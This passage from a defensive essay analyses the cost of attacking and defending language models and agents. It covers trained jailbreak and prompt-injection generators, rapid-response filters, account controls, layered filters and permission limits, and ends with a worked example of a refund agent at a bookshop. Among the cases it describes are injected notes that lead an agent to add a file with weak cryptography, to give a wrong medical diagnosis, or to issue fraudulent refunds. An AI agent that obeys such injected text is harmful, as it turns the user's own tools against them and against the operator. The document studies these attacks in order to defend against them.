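|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 50.7% | 0.2% | 100% | 63.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 64.8% | 0.7% | 96.3% | 59.3% |
| Phi-4-reasoning | 90.6% | 34.2% | 90.9% | 49.5% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 80.3% | 39.3% | 100% | 37.0% |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 76.9% | 2.0% | 100% | 96.3% |

On Gemma, the defence would have looked nearly perfect to anyone who tested only with fixed attacks, but it barely hindered the trained attacker. The extra tries explain little of this gap. At 0.7% per try, eight independent tries on Qwen3-8B would produce at least one success about 5% of the time, far below 59.3%.

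The method did much better against jailbreaks. With up to 40 attempts per request, trained attackers succeeded on 88% to 100% of requests to the undefended models and on 0% to 33% of requests to the defended ones. Those attackers had trained on only 15 requests, so attackers trained for longer might do better. Training against jailbreaks also lowered the models' scores on a general-knowledge test by about 3 to 8 percentage points, which is a large loss for a general-purpose assistant.

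### Make the one-time cost recur

Salting passwords is a successful way to make an attacker repeat work. A careful website stores a hash of each password, a scrambled value that is easy to compute from the password but impractical to reverse. Without salting, an attacker can hash a million common passwords once, save the table, and look up every stolen hash in it. To prevent this, the website adds a random value, the salt, to each password before hashing it, and stores the salt next to the hash. Two people who both choose "password" then have different hashes, and a table made for one salt is useless for another. To try the same million passwords against 1,000 users, the attacker now needs to compute a billion hashes instead of a million.

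A salt doesn't make a weak password strong. An attacker who wants one person's account still needs only a million guesses, so websites also use deliberately slow hash functions to make each guess take longer.

A good hash function ensures that work done for one salt doesn't help with another, but nothing ensures that work done against one version of a model won't help against the next. Both versions may have learned from much the same data and kept the same weakness. In McFadden and colleagues' malware tests, for example, monthly updates barely hindered a saved attack policy.

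Random variation can fail too, because an attacker can train on many variations at once, as Diaa and colleagues did with watermark keys. A developer who relies on updates should therefore test each new version against an old attack generator, then retrain the generator and record the resources used. If the old generator still works, the attacker doesn't have to retrain it after the update.

**Rapid response.** A developer can update defences as new attacks appear instead of on a schedule. In *Rapid Response*, Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) tested how much a defender can learn from a single example of each of six kinds of jailbreak. They used a language model to write 1,000 imitations of each example, aimed at different harmful requests, and trained an input filter on these and ordinary prompts. The filter cut the success rate of new attacks of the same kinds more than 240-fold. The reduction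 was more than 15-fold for altered versions, such as a jailbreak that used a different code to disguise the request. Refusals of ordinary requests rose only slightly.

Adding all the imitations to the original examples cut the average success rate across both sorts of attack from 12% to about 1.3%. The defender also amortizes, since one observed attack yields a large training set.

However, the researchers chose the altered attacks in advance, so nobody adapted an attack to the updated filter. Peng and colleagues warn that attackers who know the method may find ways round it. They also assume that the operator can recognise a jailbroken answer after sending it, and note that rapid response may be inadequate if a single answer can do serious harm.

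Fast repair matters more once an attacker has a generator. At 131 seconds per success, the illustrative figure calculated for *SALSA*, an attacker gets about 27 successes if the repair takes an hour, 660 if it takes a day, and nearly 14,000 if it takes three weeks.

Several newer systems automate the repair:

- *AdaptiveGuard* (2025) adapted to new kinds of jailbreak in 2 to 38 training steps, with a median of 2, and forgot little of what it had learned before. The count excludes the time it takes to notice an attack.
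- *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (2026) describes a small guard model in production that went through six rounds of updates, with training concentrated on the kinds of example it got wrong.
- *GuardrailAgent* (2026) looks for newly published jailbreak research on a schedule, such as weekly or monthly. That helps against people who copy published attacks, but an attacker who keeps a method private avoids this part of the defence.

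According to ITPro, OpenAI also keeps training new versions of its browser agent against its best automated attacker and prioritizes attacks that currently succeed. Even so, Fortune (2025) quotes the company as writing that prompt injection is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'".

### Make each try expensive

A hosted service can charge attackers for tries by closing their accounts. If an account costs $a$ to obtain and the operator closes it after $b$ tries, the cost of each further success becomes

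$$k\left(g + t + \frac{a}{b}\right)$$

Suppose an account costs \$5 and lasts for five tries. This adds \$1 to each try, or \$26 per success for an attack that needs 26 tries, but only \$2 for one that needs two. Account controls therefore work best alongside training that raises $k$.

Identity checks can raise $a$, since a phone number or passport is harder to obtain than an email address. But the relevant price is what an attacker pays for a verified account, and that may be low if criminals sell stolen ones. A shared payment card or device can help the operator link accounts that belong to one person.

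An attacker who trains on an open model, as IHO did with Qwen2.5-32B, avoids most of these costs because they risk an account only when they use the finished attack.

Account controls are also poorly suited to prompt injection, because the account running the agent usually belongs to the victim. Closing it would punish someone for receiving a malicious email. The operator would have to count suspicious messages by sender or website instead, and an attacker can often replace a sender address or website more easily than a verified account.

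Honest users bear much of the burden of monitoring. If a service has a million accounts, 100 of which belong to attackers, and its monitoring flags 90% of attackers and 0.1% of everyone else, it would flag 90 attackers and about 1,000 honest users. Automatic suspension would then be wrong about 92% of the time. Waiting for a second flag helps if the errors are random, but a chemistry teacher or security researcher may trigger the monitor every week. Human review reduces these mistakes, but reviewers must then read private conversations. Someone could also steal the conversations and identity documents that the service keeps.

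A reasonable compromise is to let anyone use low-risk features with little checking and require verification only for the few that could do serious damage. The operator can slow down a flagged account while someone reviews it, and delete records once they are no longer useful for linking attempts. None of this helps once people can download the model.

### Reduce what a success yields

An attack that gets past only the first layer of defence is less useful when there is a second. Suppose 5% of tries get past a model's training and a separate filter misses 10% of harmful answers. If the two fail independently, 0.5% of tries succeed, and $k$ rises from 20 to 200.

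Two layers are hard to make independent when both are language models trained on similar data, and an attacker can also train against them together. In Limbach and colleagues' tests, adding a detector to Qwen2.5-7B helped, but IHO still succeeded on most requests. A filter like Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers is useful as a layer, but a developer should measure the attack success rate against the whole system instead of multiplying the rates for its parts.

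Ordinary software can enforce permissions regardless of what the model decides. An agent with no access to a bank account can't send money from it, however well an attacker words the request. Like a certified bound, this protection doesn't depend on how long an attack takes to find, although a flaw in the software can still break it. Chen and colleagues recommend combining robust models, detectors and sandboxes, which confine a program to a restricted part of a computer. They cite recent sandbox escapes as a reason not to rely on any one layer.

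OpenAI's Atlas browser has two limits of this general kind. Fortune (2025) describes a "logged out mode", in which the agent works without the user's account credentials, and a "Watch Mode", which helps keep the user aware and in control when the agent is on a sensitive site. An injected instruction to read the user's email should achieve little if the agent isn't logged in. Tech Digest reports similar advice from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, which told organisations to focus on reducing the impact of prompt injection.

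Restricting the agent makes it less useful. A logged-out agent can't set an out-of-office reply, and a user who has to approve every step soon starts clicking "yes" without reading.

Supervision can also miss attacks that leave the user's task intact. In one test of the SecPO model, the agent still completed the user's task in 75 of the 140 successful attacks. In one of these, the user asked for a software bug to be fixed, and an injected note claimed that the tests also required an extra file with weak cryptography. The agent fixed the bug and added the file. A user who checked only the bug fix would have missed the attack.

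Restricting an agent's permissions doesn't help when the answer itself is harmful. Another injection in the same test asked for a plausible but wrong medical diagnosis, which an agent can give without access to anything. A jailbreak that asks for dangerous instructions doesn't need access either. In these cases, the developer has to make the attack fail or remove the dangerous knowledge from the model.

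### A worked choice

Suppose that the bookshop introduces an agent that reads customers' emails and issues refunds. An attacker downloads a generator and spends \$500 adapting it to the agent, so that emails containing injected text get refunds for books nobody bought. One email in 20 works, each costs 2 cents to send, and each success yields \$40. If the attacker gets 100 successes before the shop changes anything, the average cost per success is

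$$\frac{\$500}{100} + 20 \times \$0.02 = \$5.40$$

and the profit is \$34.60. The shop considers four repairs:

- **A hardened model**, which raises the number of tries per success 26-fold, as the estimate for SecPO suggests.
- **Faster updates**, which force the attacker to spend another \$500 after 50 successes instead of 100.
- **Account checks**, which accept refund requests only from accounts that cost \$10 to set up, and block each account after five suspicious emails. This adds \$2 to each try.
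- **A refund limit**, which lets the agent pay out at most \$10 and sends larger refunds to staff.

The last column assumes that somebody releases a generator that needs only a tenth as many tries.

| Repair | Cost per success | Attacker's profit | Profit with the better generator |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | \$5.40 | \$34.60 | \$34.96 |
| Hardened model | \$15.40 | \$24.60 | \$33.96 |
| Faster updates | \$10.40 | \$29.60 | \$29.96 |
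| Account checks | \$45.40 | loss of \$5.40 | \$30.96 |
| Refund limit | \$5.40 | \$4.60 | \$4.96 |
| Account checks and refund limit | \$45.40 | loss of \$35.40 | \$0.96 |

Account checks look like the best single repair against the current generator, but the better generator makes the attack profitable again. The refund limit never makes the attack unprofitable by itself, but it works about equally well against both generators. The shop should therefore start with the limit and add account checks. A hardened model is worth having if the shop can get one ready-made, since the extra protection then costs little.

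The limit also adds 20 hours of work a month if staff must handle 300 larger refunds at four minutes each. In return, 100 successful attacks would cost the shop \$1,000 instead of \$4,000.

Even with both repairs, an attacker with the better generator who spread the \$500 over 1,000 successes would make \$5.46 on each. The shop can cap the agent's total refunds at, say, \$1,000 a month, which limits the loss whatever happens to $F$, $k$ or $t$. An attacker could use up the cap out of spite, and honest customers would then have to wait for staff.

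The formula does not help with customers' home addresses, which the agent can also look up. A single leak could put someone in danger, and the attacker may not care about making a profit. The shop should therefore use its ordinary software to let the agent see only the logged-in customer's orders.
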